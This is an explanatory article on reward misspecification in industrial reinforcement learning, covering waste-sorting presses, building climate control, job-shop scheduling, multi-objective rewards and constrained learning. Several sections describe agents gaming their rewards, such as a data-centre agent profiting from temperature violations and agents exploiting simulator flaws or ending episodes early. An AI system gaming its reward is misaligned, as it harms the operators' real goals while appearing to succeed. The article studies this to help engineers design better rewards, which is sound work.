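# Reward misspecification in industrial reinforcement learning

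## How a reward steers a controller in a plant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control a machine or process by trial and error. The agent observes the process, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many thousands of rounds, its behaviour shifts towards whatever earns the most reward. Engineers write the formula that calculates the reward, rather than instructions for running the process. If the formula differs from what they intended, a problem called reward misspecification, the behaviour that scores best may be something they never wanted.

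Most plants rely on PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers rather than reinforcement learning. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, traces the PID controller to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. It compares a measured temperature, level or pressure with a set value and uses a fixed calculation to correct the difference. Some plants add advanced process control, in which a mathematical model predicts how the process will respond and sends new set values to the PID controllers. Yokogawa, which sells an alternative, says that PID controllers handle changes in weather or raw material poorly, and that model-based control cannot adapt to sudden vaporisation or large shifts in composition. Operators control the process by hand where the automation is inadequate.

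Learned controllers were still uncommon in late 2026. Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues (2023), in *ContainerGym*, described industrial applications as rare, and two years later Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025), in *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, still found adoption limited, with reward design among the obstacles. Yokogawa's learning algorithm controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days in 2022, and the company reported in June 2025 that a chemical plant had officially adopted the method (Yokogawa, 2025). That October it announced that several coordinated agents were running in Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). It then made AI functions standard in CENTUM, its control system for whole plants. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) gives 19 November as the start of sales. The claim that the new control function is reinforcement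 learning comes from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, but it matches how the June 2025 release describes the company's control AI. Le Fil IA also reports that more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been delivered since 1975, so the function could spread widely, but two weeks of sales are too few to show that it has. Most plants still run on rules that engineers wrote by hand.

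### A line that sorts and presses waste

A waste-sorting line illustrates the whole arrangement well, and researchers at Ruhr University Bochum have modelled one in several papers. In the version by Maus and colleagues, a belt carries mixed material to a sorting machine, which drops it into five containers. Two presses behind the containers turn the contents into bales. A human operator or a controller has to choose the sorting machine's mode, which makes it more accurate for one group of materials or another, and decide when to send a container's contents to a press.

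*Solving a Real-World Optimization Problem Using Proximal Policy Optimization with Curriculum Learning* (Pendyala, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2024) describes a facility with eleven containers and two processing units, called presses above. Material arrives irregularly, the sensors are noisy, and each container has its own ideal volume for emptying. A container must be emptied completely or not at all. If a bale takes 10 units of material, for example, 25 units make two bales and leave 5 units, which return to the container by a route that uses energy. Large loads are generally better because the press takes time to start up whatever the size of the load. But a container that exceeds 40 units overflows, and people have to stop and restart the facility. Waiting for the ideal volume therefore risks an overflow if no press is free when the container reaches it.

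### From state to return

The *state* describes the plant at one moment. In ContainerGym, the simulator that Pendyala and colleagues built from data on the real facility, it consists of the volume in each container and how long each press will stay busy. An *action* is one choice from a fixed list: do nothing, or empty container 1, container 2 and so on. Maus and colleagues let the agent pick the press as well, so five containers and two presses give ten pressing actions, and doing nothing makes eleven. The sorting machine has two modes, so an agent that controls the whole line chooses among 22 combinations of mode and action.

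After each action, the simulator works out the next state. If the agent waits, every container gains its average inflow plus a random amount, and the timers run down. If the agent empties a container and a press is free, the simulator sets that container to zero and the press's timer to a start-up time plus a fixed time per bale. The next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, which makes the problem a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

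A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action for each state. A person can write a simple one in a single line, such as "Whenever a press is free, empty the fullest container." A learned policy is usually a neural network, which takes the volumes and timers as input and outputs an action. Maus and colleagues, and Pendyala and colleagues in their curriculum study, both train their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while, then adjusts the network to favour the actions that turned out better than expected, keeping each adjustment small.

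"Better" here means more *reward*. ContainerGym gives a reward of 0 for doing nothing and 1 for emptying a container at its ideal volume. The reward falls off along a bell curve on either side of that volume. Trying to empty a container when no press is free brings a small penalty. An overflow brings a large penalty and ends the episode (one run of the simulation).

The agent does not try to make the next reward as large as possible. It tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later ones usually counting for less:

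return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Inflow is random, so the agent can only maximise its average return.

The discount factor γ can change which policy is best, even when the plant and the reward formula stay the same. Suppose that emptying a container now would earn 0.3, while waiting an hour, or 60 one-minute steps, would earn the full 1. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.97, it is worth about 0.16, so the agent should empty the container at once. (This comparison leaves out any rewards after the container is emptied, which a real calculation would include.) Whoever sets γ decides how much weight later rewards get, and so helps specify the task.

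### Dense, sparse and delayed rewards

Rewards also differ in timing. A *dense* reward arrives at every step or after every action. A *sparse* reward is zero except at rare events or states. A *delayed* reward arrives many steps after the decisions that led to it.

The waste line uses both dense and sparse rewards. Maus and colleagues give the sorting agent a dense reward, scoring it at every step by how far the containers' purity is above or below a threshold. The pressing agent gets most of its feedback only when it starts a press. In the larger facility, the slowest containers take up to 300 one-minute steps to reach their ideal volume, so the reward for a well-timed press can depend on about five hours of correctly choosing not to press. That reward is sparse because it comes seldom, and delayed because most of the decisions behind it were made much earlier. A reward can also be partly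 delayed without being sparse. The purity score comes every minute, but a container's purity depends on everything that has fallen into it since it was last emptied, so the score partly reflects old decisions.

Authors use "sparse" and "delayed" differently, so it is safer to check when the reward arrives than to rely on the label. Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, reserve "delayed" for a reward that comes only at the end of an episode, and use "sparse" for the cases between that and an immediate reward. By that definition, the five-hour wait for a press is not a delayed reward, because the episode continues after it, but the Bochum papers call it delayed. Other writers call any reward at the end of an episode sparse, and Holmes and Chi come close to this in their abstract, where full delay appears as the hardest level of sparsity.

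### What the operators want and what the agent gets

The *true objective* is what the plant's operators want, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. For the waste facility, Pendyala and colleagues name three parts: volumes close to the ideal, low energy use in the presses, and no breach of the safety limits. The operators will also have goals that nobody lists, such as not having to restart the line at night. The agent has no access to the true objective, so it is trained on a *proxy reward*, a formula that stands in for it.

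A proxy always differs from the true objective somewhere, but many differences are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change how the policies rank. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch that changes which policy ranks best. Suppose the engineers wanted a productive line and gave the controller one point for every container it emptied. The highest-scoring policy would empty containers as often as the presses allowed, nearly all of them far too early. The presses would run constantly on small loads and use more energy.

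An agent that learned to do this would be *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy reward while harming the true objective. This takes no cunning, because training is designed to find the policy with the highest return. Misspecification is a flaw in the reward formula, and it can exist without any hacking behaviour. A flawed formula may do no damage for a long time because the agent is too weak to find the policy that exploits it.

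Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many researchers never face this problem because they test their algorithms on established benchmarks that come with a reward function. A plant has no ready-made reward function. Roy also attributes both unwanted behaviour and inefficient learning to poor specification. These harms are distinct, because a reward function can rank every policy correctly and still be very hard to learn from.

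### One overflow, three possible faults

Suppose a trained agent goes into service on the waste line. In its second week a container overflows, and nobody in the control room can tell why.

The reward may be wrong. If the penalty for an overflow is small compared with the gain from pressing full loads, the policy with the highest return lets containers fill almost to the brim and occasionally overflow. The training has worked correctly in that case, and more of it would only make the agent better at filling containers close to the brim.

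A controller may also perform badly because the learning failed, even though the reward was right. Pendyala and colleagues write that their basic reward in principle "encodes everything the agent needs to know", yet an agent trained from scratch on the full problem learned no useful policy. Most of its training episodes ended early because of an overflow, so it had few examples of good operation to learn from.

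The fault may also lie in the simulator. Agents mostly learn in simulation, because training in a working plant could cause thousands of overflows, and every simulator leaves things out. ContainerGym uses parameters estimated from plant data and describes its simplifications as mild. Still, its model has one type of press where the facility has two, never shuts down, and ignores the leftover material that returns to a container after pressing. In the facility, each container can use only one of the two types of press. A policy that had learned to rely on any free press could let a container fill up when the only free press was one that container couldn't use. The leftovers would make overflow more likely, because a real container would start its next filling with material already in it.

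Engineers can often separate these faults by applying the training formula to records from the real plant. If the agent earned a high return in simulation but earns a low one in the plant, the simulator is probably at fault. If the return is high in both but the operators are unhappy, the formula is measuring the wrong thing. A low return in simulation is harder to interpret because returns have no natural scale, so minus 50 might be terrible or the best that anyone could do. Engineers can compare the agent with a simple hand-written rule. If the rule earns more under the same formula, the agent has failed to find a better policy.

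The same comparison helps with a common problem, an agent that has learned to do nothing. The penalties may be so heavy that idleness earns the highest return, or the agent may have stopped exploring before it found a good press. If a sensible rule for running the line scores lower than idleness, the engineers need to rewrite the reward. If it scores higher, the reward ranks at least those two policies correctly, and the engineers should look at the training first.

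Flaws in the simulation and flaws in the reward are not always easy to separate. Maus and colleagues warn that agents may exploit unforeseen features of either one, and many writers would call both reward hacking, but they need different fixes. If an agent exploits a simulated press with an impossibly short cycle time, the model of the press needs correcting. Rewriting the reward to discourage that one trick would leave the error in place for the next agent to find.

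## Turning the plant's goals into one number

A plant manager may track throughput, energy use, product quality and late orders separately, but the agent learns from a single number. Most engineers combine the figures in a *weighted sum*. They multiply each figure by a constant, its weight, and add the results, with a minus sign for anything the operators want less of. The weights fix how much of one figure the agent should trade for another. If a finished job adds 2 to the reward and a unit of energy subtracts 1, finishing a job raises the reward only if it takes less than two units of energy, even when a customer needs the job urgently.

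*Breaking the Grid* (2026) uses prices like these in a simulated job shop, a workshop that sends many different jobs through a shared set of machines. The agent allocates jobs to ten machines, each with a capacity of ten jobs per step. A finished job earns 2 and costs 1 plus the machine's wear factor. The wear factor starts at 1, rises when the machine runs above 75% of its capacity and falls when it runs below 50%. The reward formula also subtracts the standard deviation of the loads to discourage uneven allocation.

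These numbers largely determine how the shop will run. At the start, a job earns 2 and costs 2, so running every machine at full capacity earns no net reward. Once the machines wear, running at full capacity loses reward, so standing idle scores better. A better policy runs the machines lightly until the wear factor falls, then loads them just enough to keep it low. This policy makes sense if orders can wait. If the engineers had set the price of a job at 4, full capacity would earn 20 per machine in the first step, and the agent would have reason to accept some wear.

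A measure with no term in the reward formula has a weight of zero. This is sometimes harmless, because goals overlap. *SLAB* (2026) describes a scheduler for factories that make prefabricated building modules, trained with a reward only for a short *makespan*, the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last. At every order size, its schedules also had the shortest production time per module and the busiest machines of all the methods compared. But its total lateness against due dates was the lowest only for orders of 30 modules or more. A factory that schedules small orders against due dates would need a separate term for lateness.

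Engineers also choose which figure represents a goal. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes its building controllers for energy use multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity at that moment, rather than for energy use alone. Two policies that use the same amount of electricity can then earn different rewards if one runs the cooling when the grid is cleaner. The weight on this term is 0.001, which is hard to interpret without the units of the figures it multiplies.

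### Wrong prices, stand-ins and blind spots

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, including traffic control, and sorted the faults into three types.

In *misweighting*, the formula includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. The job-shop reward would be misweighted if a finished job were actually worth 4 to the owners. The agent would then protect its machines when the owners would rather have it fill orders.

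In *ontological* misspecification, the reward measures a different quantity in place of the goal. Building controllers, for example, usually measure comfort by temperature. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which poor air quality and lack of natural light each scored 9 out of 10 as influences on comfort, and uncomfortable temperature scored 8. An agent that controlled the air dampers and whose comfort score depended only on temperature could save energy in winter by letting in less fresh air, which would make the rooms stuffy without lowering the score.

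The third type is a fault of *scope*, which occurs when the formula measures the right thing over too small a part of the plant or too short a time. Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, trained agents to run a simulated office with electric cooling and gas heating. Their reward counts only electricity, so it doesn't penalize gas use. An episode can also be too short. If it lasts one shift, the agent has no reason to leave the machines in good repair for the next shift, or to empty a waste container that will overflow ten minutes after the episode ends.

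The types of misspecification need different repairs. Engineers can correct a misweighted formula by changing a constant, but if the reward counts only electricity, they have to add a gas meter to make the agent save gas. The boundaries between types are loose, though. Pan and colleagues class a reward that ignores political cost as ontological, but it could just as well be called misweighted, with the weight on political cost set to zero.

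### When small comfort violations pay

Heating and cooling make a good test of weighted sums because the formula usually has only two terms. The default reward in Sinergym, a tool for training agents on simulated buildings, is typical. As *SINERGYM* (2024) gives it, in slightly simplified notation:

reward = −ω λ_P P − (1 − ω) λ_T D

Here P is the electrical power in watts, and D is how many degrees the indoor temperature is outside the comfort range (zero if inside). The scaling constants λ_P and λ_T turn watts and degrees into numbers of similar size. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of power and comfort.

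Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, used this reward with ω = 0.5. They trained agents with three learning algorithms in a simulated office and a simulated data centre, each in three climates, and compared them with hand-written rules. The comfort range in the data centre was 18 to 27 °C. There, agents trained with an algorithm called TD3 earned more reward than the rules in every climate:

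| Climate | Controller | Mean power (W) | Time outside range | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Rules | 6,620 | 0.003% | −0.331 |
| Cool | TD3 agent | 6,254 | 29.9% | −0.326 |
| Mixed | Rules | 17,548 | 0.003% | −0.877 |
| Mixed | TD3 agent | 16,854 | 17.3% | −0.856 |
| Hot | Rules | 25,638 | 0.003% | −1.282 |
| Hot | TD3 agent | 24,022 | 14.9% | −1.216 |

The agents used 4 to 6% less power, and spent between a seventh and a third of the year outside the range. Manjavacas and colleagues describe these violations as profitable for the agent, and the profit can be roughly estimated from their averages. The rules kept conditions within the range almost all the time, so nearly all of their negative reward came from power, at about 0.05 per thousand watts. At that rate, the agent's saving of 1,616 watts in the hot climate raised its reward by about 0.081, while discomfort lowered it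 by only about 0.015.

The violations were also small. In the hot climate the temperature rose less than 0.7 °C above the upper limit and never fell below the lower one. The formula bases the penalty on the number of degrees outside the range, so many hours at a fraction of a degree too warm add very little to it. The year looks much worse when measured by the percentage of time outside the range than by the size of the deviations.

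Whether this reward is misspecified depends on what 27 °C means to the operators. If it is a preference, the agent found a better trade-off than the rules did. If the equipment must never exceed 27 °C, the formula should not have let the agent exceed it in exchange for gains elsewhere, and a hard limit would have suited the task better.

The office results look similar but probably have a different cause. In the mixed climate, an agent trained with another algorithm, SAC, let the temperature drift up to about 1.6 °C above the comfort range and 2.4 °C below it. The agent earned −0.344, while the rules earned −0.284 under the same formula, so its behavior did not maximize the reward. The office's comfort range is different in summer than in the rest of the year, and Manjavacas and colleagues attribute the larger deviations to the agent's difficulty in adapting to this change. That is a failure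 of learning, which a new weight in the reward might not fix.

They then trained agents with 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the weight on comfort. (In their formula ω is the weight on power, but in their account of this experiment it is the weight on comfort, so anyone copying a value should check which is meant.) More weight on comfort generally reduced violations, with the largest improvement between 25% and 50%, though in two cases the agent did slightly worse at 100% than at 75%. Further runs in the office at 95, 97 and 99% gave almost the same result, and the researchers concluded that the agent had reached the physical limit of what it could do.

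In the cool climate, the agent made the office more comfortable with hardly any increase in power. Manjavacas and colleagues conclude that more comfort does not always require more energy. But this appears to be the same office model that Jang and colleagues used, and its heating coils burn gas, which neither the reward nor the reported power includes. Some of the extra comfort may have come from burning more gas.

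Equal weights can also hide a very unequal trade-off. Jang and colleagues give energy and comfort a weight of 0.5 each and measure discomfort as the percentage of occupants a standard model predicts will be dissatisfied. Their scaling constants are 0.0001 per watt and 0.1 per percentage point, so one point counts as much as 1,000 watts. The penalty applies only when people are in the building and the percentage exceeds 20. At 21%, it jumps from zero to the equivalent of 21,000 watts, whereas the controllers that Manjavacas and colleagues tested in the office drew about 6,000 watts on average, even in the hot climate. An agent will therefore use much more power if that keeps the percentage just under 20. Operators may want this, since the threshold comes from an engineering standard, but it isn't apparent from the weights.

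Recording each reward term separately, as Sinergym does, lets engineers compare two agents in watts and degrees. Total rewards aren't comparable between agents trained under different weights, because each set of weights has its own scale.

### Waiting jobs and the length of a schedule

In scheduling, a reasonable stand-in for the real goal can lead the agent to pick the wrong plan. Suppose a workshop has two identical machines and five jobs, which take 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 hours. The operators want the shortest makespan, which is the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last, but the engineers give the agent a reward of −1 per hour for each job waiting to start.

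| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Job-hours of waiting | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 8 | hour 7 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 9 | hour 6 |

In the first schedule, three jobs wait for two hours and then one job waits for two more, which makes 8 job-hours. In the second, three jobs wait for two hours, two wait for the third hour and one waits for the fourth, which makes 9. Without discounting, the returns are −8 and −9, so a perfectly trained agent chooses the first schedule, even though it ends an hour later. Starting the short jobs first clears the queue quickly, but it leaves a three-hour job until last, and the other machine runs out of work before that job finishes. Every schedule that ends at hour 6 has at least 9 job-hours of waiting, because the only way to finish by then is to put the three short jobs on one machine and the two long ones on the other.

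Park, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Schedule Job-Shop Problems*, used this reward and called it "adequate for achieving a minimal makespan" because less waiting is strongly associated with a shorter schedule. The association may well be strong, but it doesn't guarantee that the schedule with the least waiting is the shortest. In their problem, unlike the example above, each step of a job needs a particular machine, but the reward can still go wrong. Suppose job X needs two hours on machine A and then five on machine B, and job Y needs one hour on A. If X goes first, Y waits two hours and everything ends at hour 7. The reward favours putting Y first, because X then waits only one hour, but everything ends at hour 8.

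On 100 random test problems, their trained scheduler still beat every simple dispatching rule in the comparison, though its schedules were on average 14.7% longer than the best possible. The reward is therefore useful for training, but finding out how much of the 14.7% comes from the reward and how much from imperfect learning would require a second scheduler trained on makespan itself.

*Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (Ariño Fernández, 2025) surveys the rewards used in this field and distinguishes those whose total matches the makespan from those that only correlate with it. A reward based on waiting jobs belongs to the second group. A reward of −1 for every hour until the last job ends belongs to the first, and it ranks the schedules in the five-job example correctly, with totals of −7 and −6. Another method estimates the shortest makespan still possible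 after each decision and subtracts any increase in that estimate. Over an episode, the increases add up to the final makespan minus the first estimate. The first estimate is the same for every schedule, so this method also ranks schedules correctly.

Ariño Fernández puts rewards based on idle time in the correlated group, but this depends on whether idle time includes the hours after a machine has finished its last job. If it does, total idle time is the number of machines times the makespan, minus the hours of work. The work is fixed, so less idle time means a shorter makespan. In the example, the longer schedule has 2 machine-hours of idle time and the shorter one has 0. If the formula ignores those hours, both schedules have no idle time and the agent gets the same reward for either.

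Even the makespan can become a poor proxy if the agent is penalized for it too often. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) describes a reward equal to minus the length of the partial schedule after each action. If the agent places the five jobs in order of starting time, the partial lengths are 2, 2, 4, 5 and 7 hours for the longer schedule, and 2, 3, 4, 6 and 6 for the shorter one. The undiscounted returns are −20 and −21, so the agent again prefers the longer schedule. Penalizing only the increase in length at each step would fix this.

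The waiting reward would be right for a workshop whose owners care more about the average completion time, as they may if each job belongs to a different customer. The formula measures that average exactly. It is 4 hours in the schedule that ends at hour 7 and 4.2 hours in the one that ends at hour 6.

### From a written specification to reward terms

Engineers in a factory often start with a written specification. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, a study by researchers at LMU Munich and Siemens, turned one into a reward line by line. In their simulated factory, up to eight agents each carry an item through a 5 × 5 grid of machines. Each item needs four tasks, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The specification asks the agents to finish quickly, use only the machines they need, keep to the marked paths, avoid collisions and stop moving during an emergency signal. The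 full reward has a term for each requirement:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Task finished | +1.0 |
| Step taken | −0.1 |
| Machine used | −0.2 |
| Path violation | −0.1 |
| Collision with another agent | −0.4 |
| Moving during an emergency signal | −1.0 |

Written this way, the specification sets trade-offs for the factory that the people who wrote it may never have discussed. A collision lowers the reward as much as four steps of delay. Moving during an emergency lowers it as much as ten, so one forbidden move raises the total reward only if it saves more than ten steps.

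When rewarded only for speed and finished tasks, the agents learned to complete their items but kept breaking the other rules. They gained nothing from these violations, because the simulator blocks an agent that tries to leave the path or enter a full cell, and a wrong machine leaves the item unchanged. The extra reward terms therefore mostly helped the agents learn sooner to do what was already in their interest. With four agents, the full set of terms clearly reduced violations and left the completion time unchanged. When Ritz and colleagues tested the terms one at a time, the path penalty did not affect speed, the penalty for using machines slowed the agents down, and collisions became rare only with a larger penalty than the other violations needed.

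With eight agents, the full reward still reduced violations, but the agents took longer to finish under all three learning algorithms tested. The emergency signal caused more trouble, because an agent that ignores it finishes sooner. Six agents trained on the full reward from the beginning learned to obey the signal but failed to finish within 50 steps. When the researchers began with a simpler reward and added the remaining penalties about halfway through training, the agents obeyed the signal and finished in reasonable time. Both groups ended training on the same reward, so the full reward could support good behaviour that the first group had failed to find.

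Ritz and colleagues suggest that if the reward does not need a requirement, the specification may not need it either. This seems risky. Their agents may need little penalty for leaving the path because the simulator prevents it, whereas a real vehicle would leave the path and hit something.

### Keeping the goals apart

Some researchers prefer not to combine the goals. They give the agent a *vector*, a list with one reward for each goal, and get a separate return for each. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes the case for this approach against Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that a single number can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of several.

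When each goal has its own return, some policies can be compared without weights. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, as *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) defines it. *ThermoLLM* (2026) plots energy use against comfort violations for five building controllers in three locations and two seasons. Its own controller, which uses a language model, had lower energy use and fewer violations than a PPO agent in five of the six cases. If only those two goals matter, it is the better choice in those five cases under any weights. In the data-centre results, the TD3 agent used less power but the rules kept the temperature in range, so neither dominates the other and the choice depends on the weights.

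Separate returns also preserve compromises that a weighted sum can never select. Suppose that policy A scores 10 on throughput and 0 on energy saving, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If throughput has weight w and energy saving has weight 1 − w, A earns 10w, B earns 10(1 − w) and C earns 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so C never wins. Yet an operator who cannot accept a zero on either goal would choose C. (Tossing a coin each week between A and B would average 5 on both goals, which beats C on paper, but every single week would still have a zero in it.)

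A third argument is that priorities change. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when energy is plentiful and carefully when it is scarce. An agent trained on one fixed weighting may need retraining each time priorities change. Pinterest's recommendation system avoids this by learning a separate estimate of future reward for each of two goals. As *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) explains, staff can then change the balance at any time by adjusting α, a number between 0 and 1. A plant could use the same design, although a bad setting might spoil a batch before anyone corrected it.

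Even so, someone must still choose how to weigh the goals. Pinterest's system needs a value for its weight α before it can recommend anything. Learning the alternatives is also more demanding, because the training has to cover many possible weightings, as *Geometric Pareto Control* (2026) points out. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a building controller that generates a Pareto set of temperature and ventilation settings, then picks one using a social welfare formula. The formula automates the selection, but someone had to decide how it balances one occupant's comfort against another's and against the energy bill.

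Keeping the goals separate lets people make this choice after training, when they know the trade-offs of each option. The operators of the hot-climate data centre could decide whether saving 1,616 watts justified temperatures up to 0.7 °C over the limit. With a weighted sum, the engineers had to make that decision in advance by choosing a weight of 0.5.

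## Taking hard requirements out of the reward

*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated cooling plant and a series of tasks for training agents on it. In the easiest task, the agent chooses how many chillers to run. These refrigeration machines cool a building's water supply and use more power than anything else in the plant. The reward rises as power use falls, and nothing in the task limits the temperature, so the best policy is to run no chillers. The researchers intended this as a first exercise, and all three learning algorithms they tested solved its simplest form in about 100 training steps.

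In a harder task, the water temperature has to stay within a range while the weather varies, and the best policy runs one or two chillers depending on conditions. Only one of the three algorithms learned this policy. Engineers can impose a requirement like this temperature range by penalizing the agent for breaking it, setting a separate limit on violations, removing forbidden actions from the agent's choices, or letting another program overrule the agent.

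### Charging for violations

The simulator's basic reward for each step, with its scaling constant set for industrial chillers, is

r = 1 / (W/1000 + 1)

where W is the plant's power in kilowatts. Suppose the pumps and fans draw 250 kW on their own, one chiller brings the total to 1,000 kW and two bring it to 1,500 kW. The rewards are then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. If the engineers subtract 0.2 for each step when the water is too warm, running no chillers still earns 0.6, so the penalty is too weak. A penalty of 0.35 works on a mild day, when one chiller is enough, because running none now earns only 0.45. On a hot day that needs two chillers, however, 0.45 is more than 0.4, and the agent turns the cooling off just when the building needs it most.

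A much larger penalty would fix this example, but it can cause trouble where the agent cannot avoid every violation. Suppose a waste press has a fast cycle that earns 1 and a slow cycle that earns 0.6. The pressure exceeds its limit in 30% of fast cycles and 2% of slow ones. The average reward per cycle depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | Fast cycle | Slow cycle | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
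| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 40 | −11.00 | −0.20 | 0 |

Any penalty between about 1.4 and 30 makes the slow cycle the best choice. A smaller one doesn't deter the agent from the fast cycle, and a larger one makes it stop pressing. The usable range is narrower early in training. If the agent exceeds the limit in 20% of slow cycles at that stage, a penalty of 10 makes each slow cycle worth −1.4 on average, and the agent may stop pressing before it learns to run the press well.

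Chervonyi and colleagues end the episode when the agent breaks a hard limit, so it loses all the rewards it would have earned afterwards. This works because their basic reward is always positive. Sinergym's default reward is never positive, so ending an episode early would spare the agent further losses, and it might overheat the building to end the episode. Roy warns that penalties can have this effect.

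Finding the right penalties also gets harder with each added rule. Roy trained agents to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. He tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it. Only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and did the task well. When he added a third rule, against running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked. A finer search might have found one that did, but each attempt took three million training steps.

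### Giving violations their own limit

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the engineers leave the requirement out of the reward and define a second quantity, the cost, with a limit of its own. The agent's problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the average return of policy π, J_C(π) is its average total cost per episode, and d is the limit. The cost might be 1 for every step when the water is too warm and 0 otherwise. With d = 2, the water may be too warm for two steps per episode on average.

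Many methods solve this problem with a penalty whose size changes during training. The agent trains on r − λc, where c is the cost of the step and λ (lambda) is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which acts as the price of a violation. After each round of training, the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The constant η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. In the mild-day example, suppose each episode has ten steps, η = 0.05 and λ starts at 0. The agent first runs no chillers, so all ten steps are too warm, and λ rises by 0.05 × (10 − 2) to 0.4. Running no chillers now earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the agent switches to one chiller, which earns 0.5. With no violations, λ then falls by 0.1 to 0.3, where the two choices earn the same.

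The penalty for each warm step in this example settles around 0.3, and the best policy leaves the chiller off for two of the ten steps. An agent will generally use its whole allowance if doing so raises the reward. Economists call the final penalty the *shadow price*. Here it means that allowing one more warm step would raise the return by about 0.3.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) tested the method on a simulated factory with a carbon limit. The agent decides how much to produce and whether to use cheap energy that emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide per unit or expensive energy that emits 0.5. The reward is discounted profit, and the limit on discounted emissions is 31.35.

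| Policy | Profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no limit | 257.8 | 99.08 |
| Agent with a Lagrange multiplier | 178.4 | 28.44 |
| Exact best policy within the limit | 186.4 | 31.35 |

The multiplier rose from zero to about 1.40, fairly close to the true shadow price of 1.20, without anyone having to choose a penalty in advance. But the agents' figures are averages over ten training runs, and at least one of the constrained agent's runs must have exceeded the emissions limit of 31.35. Its emissions averaged 28.44 with a standard error of 3.60, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 between runs. Because emissions cannot be negative, ten runs that all stayed under the limit could not have that average and vary that much.

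Even when training succeeds, the limit is guaranteed to hold only on average. An average of two warm steps per episode could mean two in every episode, or none in four episodes and ten in the fifth. The best policy may also be partly random. In another of Rawat's examples, which limits how often the agent may replace an engine, the best fixed rule never replaces one and earns 3.45. A policy that replaces a worn engine with a probability of 41% at each decision earns 4.67, but a maintenance manager may not want to make that decision at random.

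Roy argues that constrained learning, which researchers have used almost entirely for safety, can also make rewards easier to specify. If each time step is scored 1 when the agent breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, the limit is the share of time the agent may spend breaking it. In the hot-climate data centre, the TD3 agent spent 14.9% of the year outside the temperature range. The operators could have asked for at most 1% without knowing what weight on comfort would produce it.

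His experiments also showed two ways the method can fail. When he gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing and performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers so that they could not exceed 1 prevented this. When he imposed five feasible rules at once, the agent obeyed them all but made no progress towards its goal. It improved after he added a constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. It learned faster still when the multiplier on that constraint could also increase the weight of the main reward.

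The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the agent also breaks the limits while the multiplier is still adjusting. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) traces many training violations to agents that underestimate future costs. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but a working plant needs another form of protection.

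### Removing forbidden actions

*Action masking* prevents the agent from choosing an action that breaks a known rule. At each step, a program checks every action against the rules. The policy network gives each action a score, and the program sets the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity before converting the scores into probabilities. If three actions would have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the mask, and the first is forbidden, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. On the waste line, a mask could remove every pressing action while both presses are busy.

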